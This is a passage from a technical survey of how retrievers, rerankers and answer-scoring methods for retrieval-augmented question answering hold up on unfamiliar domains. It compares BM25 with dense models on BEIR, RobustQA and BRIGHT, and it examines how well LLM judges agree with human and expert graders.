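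Comparing retrievers against BM25 also requires everyone to use the same version of BM25. Velev and Spitz (2026) note in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* that *BEIR* indexed titles and text as separate fields, which gives different scores from indexing them as a single field.

### What goes wrong on unfamiliar text

Dua and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen failures of Spider, the dense retriever that did best on their source domain. They identified two recurring problems but did not report how many of the 50 failures each one caused.

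One of Spider's problems was a preference for short passages, which setting a minimum passage length corrected in the mixed index. That test used the source domain, so it doesn't show that a length limit would improve Spider's results on, say, clinical case reports.

*BEIR* contains similar evidence from a real target domain. On TREC-COVID, the documents in TAS-B's top ten had a median length of 10 words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Presumably many of those were entries with little more than a title. TAS-B scored well below ANCE, even after annotators judged the retrieved documents that had lacked relevance labels. On Touché-2020, the medians were 14 and 89 words, and TAS-B again scored lower. Both retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, so the training passages can't explain the difference in document length. Thakur and colleagues attribute it to the loss function, the formula minimised during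 training, which can favour shorter or longer documents. Such a preference would be easy to miss on MS MARCO, where passages average 56 words.

The other problem was words like "plant", whose usual meaning differs between Wikipedia and PubMed. One of their examples is a question about what the "plants of narora kakrapar tarapur" produce. These are nuclear power stations in India. BM25 doesn't distinguish between the two meanings of "plant", but "narora", "kakrapar" and "tarapur" are so rare that they dominate its score, and a passage containing them is almost certainly about the right plants. A dense retriever has to encode these names in the same vector as the rest of the text, and if they hardly appeared in its training data, "plants" probably has too much influence.

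Learned term weights failed in a different way. DeepCT uses a language model to estimate how important each word in a passage is, and BM25 then uses these estimates instead of word counts. The model learned from MS MARCO which words matter to people searching the web. If it gives a low weight to the word that a new user searches for, BM25 can't easily find the passage. DeepCT scored below BM25 on all 18 of *BEIR*'s other datasets. One of its worst results was on FEVER, where it scored 0.353 against BM25's 0.753. FEVER uses Wikipedia, but its queries are claims to check, so the unfamiliar task may have mattered more than the documents.

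By contrast, docT5query keeps the original words and only adds questions that a model predicts the document could answer. A bad prediction adds some noise but removes nothing, which may be why this method transferred much better.

The size of DeepCT's failure is less certain than the 2021 figures suggest. Velev and Spitz ran a different copy of the model with the settings from its original publication. It averaged 0.375 on 14 of *BEIR*'s datasets, 12% below BM25's 0.427. But their copy also did worse than BM25 on MS MARCO, so it may not be a faithful version.

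Narrow training data is the remaining cause, and the two rerankers provide the best evidence for it. Broad pretraining seems to limit this effect. The retriever in Atlas-xxl has the same base model as DPR, and its last training stage also used Natural Questions, but it had already trained on a large text collection together with the model that writes the answers. Across the eight *RobustQA* domains, DPR trails BM25 by an average of 8.2 points, while the Atlas-xxl retriever leads BM25 by 7.1, though this is much less than its 25-point lead on Natural Questions.

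Pretraining does not always make a dense retriever reliable on unfamiliar collections. Contriever, which was pretrained on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned on MS MARCO, beat BM25 on two of the seven datasets that Dua and colleagues used but trailed it by 27 points on BioASQ.

### Newer retrievers on the old benchmarks

Velev and Spitz tested 33 retrievers under nearly identical conditions. They included only retrievers with more than 100 citations, so the newest models are missing. Five of *RobustQA*'s domains come from LoTTE. MRR@10 depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage.

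| Retriever | MS MARCO (MRR@10) | *BEIR*, 14 datasets (nDCG@10) | LoTTE (hit@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.185 | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| DPR | 0.106 | 0.251 | 0.279 |
| SimLM | 0.342 | 0.335 | 0.462 |
| TAS-B | 0.340 | 0.427 | 0.572 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.397 | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.403 | 0.508 | 0.701 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.317 | 0.560 | 0.774 |
| GTE (large) | 0.361 | 0.587 | 0.794 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.389 | 0.612 | 0.876 |

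In 2021, none of the dense retrievers in *BEIR* beat BM25 on average. Now 24 of the 32 systems compared with BM25 beat it, and TAS-B ties with it. The seven that trail it are older models such as DPR, ANCE and SPARTA. Some of this progress comes from developers training on parts of *BEIR* since then, rather than from better transfer to unfamiliar data. For example, the tested version of RetroMAE was trained on *BEIR* datasets.

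The 2021 warning that strong in-domain results may not carry over to other collections still holds. SimLM does better than EmbeddingGemma on MS MARCO but far worse on the other two benchmarks, where it falls below BM25. SPLADE-v3 has the best MS MARCO score of all 33 retrievers but trails several embedding models on the other two.

Learned term weights can transfer to unfamiliar collections: SPLADE-v3, which uses them, beats BM25 by 19% on *BEIR*. It weights words over its whole vocabulary, so it can also give weight to related words that a passage doesn't contain. The failure of DeepCT and SPARTA apparently came from their designs or training.

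Retrievers that transfer well have also become faster. On *BEIR*, with four powerful graphics processors, GTE, which uses one vector per document, took 37 milliseconds per query and NV-Embed-v2 took 159. Both clearly beat ColBERTv2, but they are newer and were trained differently, so this doesn't show that one vector per passage is the better design. In *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), late interaction still ranks first among smaller models on English *BEIR*.

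Published scores of newer embedding models can be too optimistic for a new corpus. Many of these models expect an instruction before the query, and some developers write a different one for each dataset. When Velev and Spitz used one general instruction per model, NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.027 below its published *BEIR* result and KaLM-Embedding about 0.09 below. Velev and Spitz suspect the instructions are the reason. A team with an unfamiliar collection has no instruction tested on it, so the lower scores are probably more realistic.

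### Current results on newer collections

*HAKARI-Bench* covers 551 retrieval tasks in 43 languages, using small versions of many existing benchmarks. Apart from BM25, all 55 models have about a billion parameters or fewer. Tateno reports an average nDCG@10 of 64.9 out of 100 for the best dense retriever and 50.2 for BM25. Most tasks have no more than about 10,000 documents, and small collections tend to favour dense retrieval, so the gap might be narrower with full-size collections.

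BM25 ranked only 24th among the 38 systems that search a whole corpus, but it came first on both benchmarks of long documents, probably because a single vector can't hold everything in a long text. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a developer with lengthy manuals or contracts. BM25 also beat a small embedding model on both the smallest and the largest version of the synthetic company archive that Wang and colleagues searched.

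The embedding models did better on *FreshStack*. Its questions average 350 to 500 tokens, and many contain code or error messages. Thakur and colleagues tested three embedding models on five topics, and the models beat BM25 in 13 of the 15 comparisons. E5 Mistral lost on the web framework Laravel, scoring 0.250 to BM25's 0.319, and BGE lost narrowly on LangChain. Combining the rankings of all four retrievers worked better than any single one on four of the five topics.

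BRIGHT is a harder test for every type of retriever. It contains 1,384 real questions from twelve datasets, on subjects including biology, economics, programming puzzles and competition mathematics, according to *BracketRank* (2026). According to *QReason* (2026), finding the right document takes more than shared words or an obvious similarity in meaning. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a robotics programmer who can't see debug messages. The relevant document is a file that sets the default log level to "info", and the retriever has to connect the symptom to this cause.

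In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026), BM25 averages an nDCG@10 of only 14.5 out of 100 on BRIGHT, while retrievers designed for questions that require an inference score between 24.4 and 28.9. General embedding models do little better than BM25. In *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores 64.1 on the retrieval tasks of MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, but 16.3 on BRIGHT. The best single retriever in *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* reaches 38.1, and a system that also expands the question and reranks the results reaches 46.8. The papers use somewhat different set-ups, but the differences in scores are large enough to matter. A retriever can evidently do well on ordinary semantic search and still transfer poorly to questions that require an inference.

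RTEB is meant to be closer to commercial use. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* has 30 tasks in areas such as law, finance, code and healthcare, and uses both open and closed datasets. The maintainers have temporarily removed the column for private results. Tateno notes that RTEB mainly compares embedding models with one another, not with other designs such as keyword search. Without a BM25 score for each corpus, a low result could again mean either poor transfer or a difficult collection.

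### When a reranker helps

In 2021, adding a reranker to BM25 was the safest way to improve results on an unfamiliar corpus. Reranking still helps BM25 on *FreshStack*, but it helps stronger retrievers much less. The table shows α-nDCG@10 averaged over the five topics. Thakur and colleagues gave the same commercial reranker the top 100 passages from each retriever.

| First stage | Alone | With reranker |
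|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.218 | 0.334 |
| E5 Mistral | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| BGE | 0.269 | 0.333 |
| Voyage-large-2 | 0.289 | 0.341 |
| All four combined | 0.343 | 0.358 |

After reranking, average scores hardly depend on which single retriever ran first. But reranking lowered some individual scores. On Laravel, it raised BM25's score from 0.319 to 0.414 and lowered the combined ranking's from 0.426 to 0.319. Something similar happened on Angular, another web framework. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the reranker is better at some programming languages, such as Python. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reranker improved BM25's results on both topics. Perhaps the embedding models supplied plausible but unhelpful passages that BM25 had left out, and the reranker moved them to the top.

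Tateno also finds that older types of reranker do well on only a narrow range of text. Each reranker reordered the same 100 or so candidates, which always included a correct one. Over all 551 tasks, only Qwen3-Reranker, which builds on a language model, beat the best dense retriever on these candidates, by 68.0 to 65.5. Conventional multilingual cross-encoders scored about 63. The best of them beat the dense retriever when both questions and documents were short, the kind of text most of them had trained on.

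On the BRIGHT benchmark, using an older reranker can give worse results than not reranking. MonoT5-3B averages 8.4 in *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026), well below BM25's 14.5. Rank1-7B, which reasons about each passage before scoring it, averages almost 20. Even a reasoning reranker depends on the passages the first stage retrieves, and Rank-R1 reaches only 16.4 when it reranks BM25's results.

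*A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) recommends a fast first-stage retriever such as BM25 if a reranker follows. Its evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used BM25 and rerankers to create the relevance labels. On an unfamiliar corpus, testing with a small set of independently labelled questions would be a better way to decide whether to add a reranker.

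## Scoring answers across domains

A generator can fail even when the retriever finds every passage it needs, so benchmarks also score the written answers. Older benchmarks count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while newer ones mostly use a language model as a judge. With either method, answers of equal quality can score differently in different domains.

### Exact match and token F1

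The two usual word-based measures come from *SQuAD* (2016). Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to any of the references and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. If an answer and a reference have m words in common,

precision P = m / (words in the answer)

recall R = m / (words in the reference)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score for a question is the highest F1 over all its references, so adding a reference can raise the score but never lower it. The benchmark averages these scores. Suppose the company question has the references "get money" and "raise money", and a system answers "to raise money". Exact match is 0. F1 is 0.4 against "get money" and 0.8 against "raise money", so the system scores 0.8.

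Long answers score low on this measure. If a correct 40-word answer contains a three-word reference, precision is 3/40, recall is 1, and F1 is about 0.14. In general, an answer of n words that contains a whole reference of k words scores 2k/(n + k). With a nine-word reference, about the average for finance, the 40-word answer would score 0.37 without being any better.

Token F1 penalizes short answers when the reference is long. A system that always gives two correct words scores 1 against a two-word reference, as is typical of Natural Questions, but only 0.36 against a nine-word one. Finance questions can therefore look harder or easier than encyclopedia questions depending on how much the system writes. In *RobustQA*, Han and colleagues attribute the low F1 on finance largely to this difference in length. Systems trained on Natural Questions tended to pick out names or short phrases from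 the finance posts, while the references were often complete phrases.

People don't reach an F1 of 100%. *SQuAD* collected several human answers per question and scored one against the others, which gave an exact match of 77.0% and an F1 of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". On the development questions, human F1 was 93.9% for dates but 82.4% for verb phrases. The F1 ceiling is probably lower in domains where most answers are reasons or advice than in those where most are names or dates.

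Misrahi and colleagues also used two simpler measures. Match checks whether the answer contains a reference answer verbatim, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Neither penalises long answers. But match was at or near zero for every system they tested on finance, where the references are whole passages, and recall gives credit for common words, so a long answer can score points without answering the question.

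### Grading against a reference with a language model

Misrahi and colleagues relied mainly on LLMEval, a measure from *BERGEN* (Rau, Déjean and colleagues, 2024), a software library for making experiments with retrieval-augmented generation comparable. A language model receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, but not the retrieved passages. It grades the system's answer 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, and the benchmark averages these grades. An average of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the answers are correct and the rest wrong, or that 20% are correct and the rest partly correct.

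For the question of which topoisomerase (an enzyme) is essential in yeast, the reference answer is "topoisomerase II". One system answered that topoisomerase I is essential and topoisomerase II is not. Match scored this answer 1 because it contains the reference's words, while LLMEval scored it 0. LLMEval can also recognise a "yes" expressed in other words. In a kind of failure that Misrahi and colleagues call rare, LLMEval marked an answer wrong that named the correct database of mutations but mentioned another one at the end.

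Misrahi and colleagues graded Llama-3-8B's answers with two judges, SOLAR-10.7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. For the datasets below, word recall is the same in both sets of results, so apparently only the judge changed.

| Dataset | SOLAR, closed-book | SOLAR, with retrieval | Llama, closed-book | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Science | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
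| Finance | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Course syllabi | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| IBM support notes | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

With SOLAR as the judge, retrieval adds 0.31 on science and 0.10 on the IBM notes, but with Llama as the judge, the gains are 0.10 and 0.31. The judges also differ on whether retrieval hurts on the syllabi. Subtracting a constant from one judge's scores can't correct for this, because the difference between the judges varies by dataset and changes sign. Misrahi and colleagues support LLMEval by citing its high correlation with GPT-4's grades, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

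### Checking claim by claim

*RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) breaks each answer into individual claims to distinguish incomplete answers from partly false ones, which a single grade doesn't do. It takes the question, the retrieved passages, the system's answer and a reference answer. One language model extracts the claims from both answers, and a checking model decides whether each claim follows from another text.

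Suppose the reference answer to the company question makes four claims: going public raises money, the shares are easy to trade, the company can issue new shares, and employees with options gain. A system retrieves the two posts about raising money and a passage about public transport, then answers that companies go public to raise money and get publicity.

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
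|---|---|---|
| Precision | Answer's claims that the reference supports | 1/2 |
| Recall | Reference's claims that the answer supports | 1/4 |
| Claim recall | Reference's claims that the retrieved passages support | 3/4 |
| Context precision | Passages supporting at least one reference claim | 2/3 |
| Context utilisation | Retrieved reference claims that the answer uses | 1/3 |
| Faithfulness | Answer's claims that the passages support | 1/2 |
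| Hallucination | Answer's claims that neither passages nor reference support | 1/2 |

The overall score, the F1 of precision and recall, is 0.33. The retriever found three of the four claims and the generator used only one, so most of the loss comes from the generator. This breakdown gives a developer some of the information that a test with oracle passages would. Publicity may well be a real reason for going public, but the tool counts it as a hallucination only because neither the reference nor the passages mention it.

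To validate RAGChecker's scores, Ru and colleagues had two people compare 280 pairs of answers from eight systems in ten domains. The tool's overall scores correlated at 0.62 with their preferences, versus 0.43 for ROUGE-L and 0.35 for BLEU, two older measures of word overlap. The two people's preferences correlated at 0.70 with each other. Each domain had only 28 pairs, too few to establish whether the tool works equally well in every domain. For six of the domains, GPT-4 had expanded the short references into long ones, which may have favoured the systems that used GPT-4 as their generator.

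The scores also depend on style. Misrahi and colleagues compared a small model before and after further training. The original model often began by restating the question, and the extractor treated these restatements as claims. It extracted 96 claims containing words like "question" and "ask" from the original model's answers and 15 from the trained model's. No passage supports a claim about what the question is asking, so the restatements lowered the faithfulness score and raised the hallucination score, even though they weren't misleading.

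### The RAG-QA Arena comparison

In *RAG-QA Arena*, a judge compares the system's answer with the human-written answer from LFRQA and either picks the better one or declares a tie. Han and colleagues used an early-2024 version of GPT-4 as the judge. It receives the question and both answers, with the answers in shuffled order so that a preference for one position shouldn't consistently help either side. The instructions put truthfulness first, then the amount of true and helpful information. A system's score is the share of questions on which it beats LFRQA, sometimes with ties added.

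The judge does not receive the retrieved passages. Han and colleagues argue that including them would lengthen the input and could mislead the judge when retrieval fails, and that the LFRQA answer already summarises the relevant documents.

Comparing each system with LFRQA also costs less than comparing every pair of systems. For K systems, it takes K comparisons per question instead of K(K − 1)/2, or 11 instead of 55 for the 11 systems in the study. Judging one system on all 16,100 or so questions costs about $300, or roughly two cents per comparison. Judging all 11 against LFRQA costs about $3,300, while judging all pairs would cost about $16,500. A twelfth system would add one comparison per question instead of 11.

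Comparing each system only with LFRQA loses some information, because when two systems both lose on a question, the result doesn't show which gave the better answer. To see whether this matters, Han and colleagues added comparisons between all pairs of systems on 1,400 questions and computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The ranking was practically the same as the one based on win rates. However, the systems in this check mostly lost to LFRQA. Systems that almost always beat it would be hard to tell apart by their win rates.

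Han and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 700 questions, 100 from each domain. Three annotators judged each pair under nearly the same instructions as the judge, and the majority decided the human verdict.

| System compared with LFRQA | System wins, people (%) | System wins, judge (%) | Ties, people (%) | Ties, judge (%) | Pearson correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
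| GPT-4 | 29.9 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 31.7 | 36.9 | 13.9 | 4.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | 24.0 | 24.7 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which judge and people agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. For GPT-4's answers, p_e is about 0.47, so a kappa of 0.44 implies agreement on roughly 70% of the questions. Han and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems generous given disagreement on the other 30%. But many of the disagreements cancel out in the totals, so the judge's win rates are within about five points of the people's and give the same ranking of the three systems. The method is therefore better for ranking systems over many questions than for deciding whether a particular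 answer is good.

These figures pool all seven domains, so a kappa of 0.44 could come from a judge that is equally reliable in every domain or from one that does well on lifestyle questions and poorly on biomedical ones. With only 100 questions per domain, the agreement rate in each would be uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

### Length, style and self-preference

Longer answers can legitimately win in the Arena because the instructions favor complete ones. It is harder to tell whether the judge also favors length or polish for its own sake. Han and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing the LFRQA answers with lists of the short *RobustQA* spans. The written answers had to include all the spans, so much of the content is the same, and the main difference is in the writing, along with some added detail. People preferred the written answer 83.9% of the time and the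 list 6.1% of the time, while the judge chose the written answer 95.6% of the time and the list 1.0%. People also care about readability, but the judge's preference was even more one-sided.

Earlier research on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that found biases towards longer answers, certain positions and the judge's own output. It also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that used a different benchmark and a separate grading guide for each question and found no evidence of length bias. Shuffling the order of the answers addresses only the position bias.

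GPT-4 both competed in the Arena and judged it, so it could have favoured its own answers. The comparison with human judges shows no sign of this, since GPT-4 as judge gave itself a win rate 2.1 points higher than people did, but gave Mixtral one 5.2 points higher.

### Judging specialist facts

A judge that sees only two answers has no source to check them against. If a system's answer includes a true medical fact that the LFRQA answer lacks, the judge has to recognise it from memory. Human annotators are instructed to treat information as untruthful if its truth is hard to determine, and the judge is given nearly the same instructions. A system can therefore lose because it found a useful document that was missing from the original relevance labels. A judge with little knowledge of the field might also accept a plausible falsehood.

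The same problem arises in grading against a reference. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) uses exam questions modified into a form that can have more than one correct answer, so the judge needed medical knowledge beyond the answer key. Medical experts each graded 200 answers, and the judge's agreement with them reached a kappa of 0.649. This is higher than in the Arena, but deciding whether an exam answer is correct is usually easier than choosing between two long explanations.

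Judges in specialist fields often err by being too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on questions about statutes, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. Many of the rejected answers were true but not specific enough for the judge. The raters weren't necessarily legal specialists, but they had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. Access to the documents may partly make up for missing expertise, so there is reason to doubt the Arena's decision to withhold documents in specialist domains.

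*ECG-LLM* (2025) found the same tendency in questions about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. An expert confirmed every sampled answer that the judge had marked correct, but accepted nearly half of those it had marked wrong. Overall agreement was 80%.

Judging errors can make a system's accuracy appear to differ between domains when it doesn't. In the legal test, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted. In the electrocardiography sample, the figures imply a rate of about 25%. If a system were right 80% of the time in both fields, these rates would give it scores of about 68% and 60%. The studies used different questions, systems and graders, so the fields themselves may not explain the different error rates. Still, a developer would need an expert-graded sample from each domain to know how much of an eight-point gap reflects a real difference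 in accuracy.

Agreement between LLM judges and experts also varies widely in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A benchmark that reports only the higher figure counts the judge as correct whenever it agrees with any expert, even one the majority disagreed with.

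*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) finds agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as information extraction, but 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, LLM judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so part of the problem is that no single correct grade exists. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o on the correctness of 75% of clinical answers, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. A judge's agreement with experts in one medical specialty is therefore weak evidence of how well it will grade answers in another, and weaker still for a different domain such as finance.

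Raw agreement can also overstate how well a judge detects errors. If 95% of answers contain no dangerous error, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches no dangerous errors. Its kappa would be zero. A benchmark should therefore report kappa, or the rates of false passes and false failures, along with raw agreement.

### Combining scores over domains

Benchmarks usually summarise the domain scores in one average, and the result depends heavily on whether each question or each domain gets equal weight. *RobustQA* has 47,932 test questions, and 31,760 of them come from SearchQA, whose answers average 1.7 words. The table combines the published token F1 scores of two systems in several ways. Both systems used Natural Questions in their last training stage.

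| Method | Atlas-xxl | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, for comparison | 62.4 | 57.6 |
| Each question counts equally | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Each of the four sources counts equally | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Each of the eight domains counts equally | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Same, without SearchQA | 31.4 | 29.5 |
| Worst domain (finance) | 21.3 | 18.9 |

If each question counted equally, Atlas-xxl would seem to have lost nothing in the new domains, and Flan-T5-xxl would seem to have improved. Han and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores of the eight domains, but their average still includes a SearchQA score more than twice that of any other domain except biomedicine. The two systems' scores vary across domains in nearly the same way, so every method ranks Atlas-xxl first. For other systems, the ranking can depend on the method, and an average can also hide which domains a lead comes from.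 In *RAG-QA Arena*, the overall win rate gives each question equal weight, and GPT-4o leads Mixtral-8x22B by 2.4 points. Without the biomedical questions, the lead shrinks to about half a point.

Reporting every domain separately avoids these problems and lets readers apply their own weights. A hospital can look at the biomedical score and ignore the recreation score. But a long list of scores makes it harder to choose one system for all domains, and readers may treat small differences as meaningful.

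The lowest domain score is useful to a developer who needs a minimum standard in every domain, because a high score on SearchQA can't make up for a failure on finance. However, it may be noisy if that domain has few questions. A low score could also reflect a difficult domain or an unsuitable measure rather than poor transfer. For example, finance has the longest reference answers in *RobustQA*, so token F1 may understate how well systems that write short answers do there.

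Comparing a system with a baseline in the same domain removes some of this difficulty, as the comparison with BM25 does for retrieval. For example, Atlas-xxl scored 45.3 on biomedicine and 21.3 on finance, while an older reader that copies out spans scored 28.4 and 9.3. Atlas-xxl's lead was about 17 points on biomedicine and 12 on finance, so most of its 24-point drop between the domains affects both systems. This doesn't prove that finance is inherently harder, because both systems learned from Natural Questions and the comparison also cancels out any weakness they both acquired there. A reader trained on finance questions would be a better baseline for measuring how much unfamiliar data lowers scores, but training one requires labelled examples.

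Comparing a model's score with retrieval to its closed-book score, which it gets without documents, measures how much the documents contribute. With SOLAR as the judge, Llama-3-8B with retrieval scored 0.63 on film plots and 0.62 on lifestyle questions. Its closed-book scores were 0.32 and 0.51, so retrieval added 0.31 on film plots but only 0.11 on lifestyle questions. The gains were similar with the Llama judge, at 0.35 and 0.15. On the IBM notes, however, the gain was three times as large with one judge as with the other, so gains need to be checked against human grades, just as the scores do.

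## Where whole systems lose accuracy in new domains

Every question-answering system that Han and colleagues tested in *RobustQA* lost more than a third of its token F1 when moved from Natural Questions to the eight other domains. The table shows four of these systems, all last trained on Natural Questions. In the new domains, ColBERTv2 retrieved passages for the extractive reader, which copies out spans, and for Flan-T5-xxl, a generator with 11 billion parameters. The two versions of Atlas used their own retriever.

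| System | Natural Questions | Eight-domain average | BioASQ | SearchQA | Six finance and forum domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive reader | 49.37 | 18.81 | 28.36 | 43.30 | 13.13 |
| Atlas-base | 51.87 | 28.29 | 39.55 | 59.20 | 21.27 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 57.60 | 35.49 | 47.04 | 77.21 | 26.61 |
| Atlas-xxl | 62.44 | 37.31 | 45.31 | 78.51 | 29.11 |

The eight-domain average F1 of about 35 is far too low an estimate for trivia and too high for finance. Flan-T5 scored almost 20 points higher on SearchQA than on Natural Questions, but 31 points lower on the six finance and forum domains. SearchQA's trivia clues contain many identifying details, and language models already know many of the answers. In tests by Misrahi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B scored 0.55 out of 1 on SearchQA without documents.

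Atlas-base and the extractive reader are about the same size and only 2.5 points apart on Natural Questions. In the new domains, Atlas-base led by 9.5 points even though it retrieved worse passages, with an average hit@5 of 49% compared with 63% for ColBERTv2. Its advantage must therefore come from how it answers. It writes answers instead of copying them, and it was trained on much more varied text, but this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

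### How much of the drop is answer length

Longer reference answers alone could explain Flan-T5's whole drop in F1, from 57.6 on Natural Questions to 26.6 in the six finance and forum domains. Reference answers average 2.3 words in Natural Questions and 8.1 words in the six domains. If Flan-T5 kept writing 2.3-word answers, and all of their words appeared in the references, its F1 on a correct answer would be 2 × 2.3 / (2.3 + 8.1) = 0.44. If it were also right as often as on Natural Questions, it would score about 0.44 × 57.6 = 25, slightly below its actual score.

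That is an extreme case. If Flan-T5's answers grew to five words, a correct one would score 0.76 and the expected average would be 44, so length would explain about 14 of the 31 points. The calculation is also crude, because when a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts, and that may be a short one. But length could plausibly account for half the drop or more.

The scores from the six domains don't show whether reference length or retrieval quality explains the differences in F1. F1 is lowest on finance, which has the longest references, and highest on writing, which has the shortest. But ColBERTv2 also retrieved worst on finance and best on writing.

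BioASQ is a cleaner test, because its answers average 2.4 words. Flan-T5 lost 11 points there, Atlas-xxl 17 and the extractive reader 21. ColBERTv2's hit@5 was only about 5 points lower on BioASQ than on Natural Questions. So at least in biomedicine, neither answer length nor retrieval seems to explain the loss fully.

### Bad passages or bad answers

An experiment by Dua and colleagues comes closer to separating retrieval errors from answering errors. They first gave the top 100 passages from BM25 to a reader trained on general-purpose data. They then gave the same passages to a reader trained on the target dataset. Finally, they gave the target-trained reader passages known to contain the answer. The table shows token F1 for four of their datasets.

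| Dataset | Answer in BM25's top 100 (%) | Source-trained reader | Target-trained reader, same passages | Target-trained reader, oracle passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar-S (software) | 83.1 | 11.1 | 61.8 | |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 62.1 | 38.9 | 55.9 | 84.1 |
| NewsQA (news) | 51.3 | 6.4 | 30.6 | 65.2 |
| CliCR (case reports) | 45.1 | 6.1 | 34.5 | 51.2 |

(The paper's definitions of the last two conditions contradict each other, but the higher scores evidently belong to the oracle passages. Quasar-S has no labelled passages.)

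On Quasar-S, BM25 found a passage containing the answer for 83% of the questions, but the source-trained reader had an F1 of only 11. The target-trained reader scored 61.8 with the same passages, so most of the loss comes from the reader. Some of the passages merely contain the right words, as in the Oval Office example, but that can't be the main cause of the low score. A developer who saw only the F1 of 11 might have tried to improve the retriever, which already worked well.

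The relative gains from the reader and the passages differ on other datasets. On BioASQ, changing the reader gained 17 points and changing the passages gained another 28. On CliCR, the reader change gained 28 points and the passage change another 17. NewsQA gained more from the passages than from the reader, but many of its questions are too vague without the original story, so the oracle passage also supplies context missing from the question.

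These gains reflect more than better reading and retrieval. Training on the target dataset teaches a reader the expected style of answer as well as the subject, and perhaps some of the answers themselves. The gains also depend on the order of the changes. Better passages might have helped much less before the reader was retrained, since the source-trained reader couldn't make good use of the passages it already had.

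Misrahi and colleagues gave oracle passages to three newer generators that had no special training for the task: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A language model graded their answers from 0 to 1. Even with these passages, the generators scored between 0.73 and 0.83 on Natural Questions and between 0.69 and 0.79 on BioASQ.

Misrahi and colleagues found that replacing passages retrieved by SPLADE-v3 and a reranker with oracle passages raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.70 to 0.83 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.775 to 0.780 on BioASQ. The BioASQ gain is far smaller than the 28-point gain that Dua and colleagues found. One reason for the difference is that Dua and colleagues used BM25. With BM25 alone, Llama-3-8B scored 0.675. The later BioASQ set also includes yes-or-no questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. How much accuracy a system loses to retrieval therefore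 depends on the retriever as well as the domain.

Some of the remaining shortfall clearly comes from misreading. One question asks whether the protein APOBEC3B is mainly in the cytoplasm or the nucleus. The documents place it mainly in the nucleus and a related protein, APOBEC3G, in the cytoplasm. The model mixed up the two and answered "cytoplasmic". But the judge also makes occasional mistakes, so generator errors may not account for the full 20 to 30 points.

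### When retrieval makes answers worse

Misrahi and colleagues also compared answers written with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the scores for Llama-3-8B and the change for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's text gives two different figures for the average gain on long answers, so the results for individual datasets are more reliable.

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, closed-book | Llama-3-8B, with retrieval | Change, 8B | Change, 1B |
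|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.76 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Covid-19 research | 0.46 | 0.61 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Finance | 0.55 | 0.51 | -0.04 | -0.04 |
| Lifestyle | 0.51 | 0.62 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Recreation | 0.47 | 0.58 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Science | 0.33 | 0.64 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| Technology | 0.43 | 0.64 | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| Writing | 0.53 | 0.67 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| SearchQA | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 | +0.19 |
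| Film plots | 0.32 | 0.63 | +0.31 | +0.29 |
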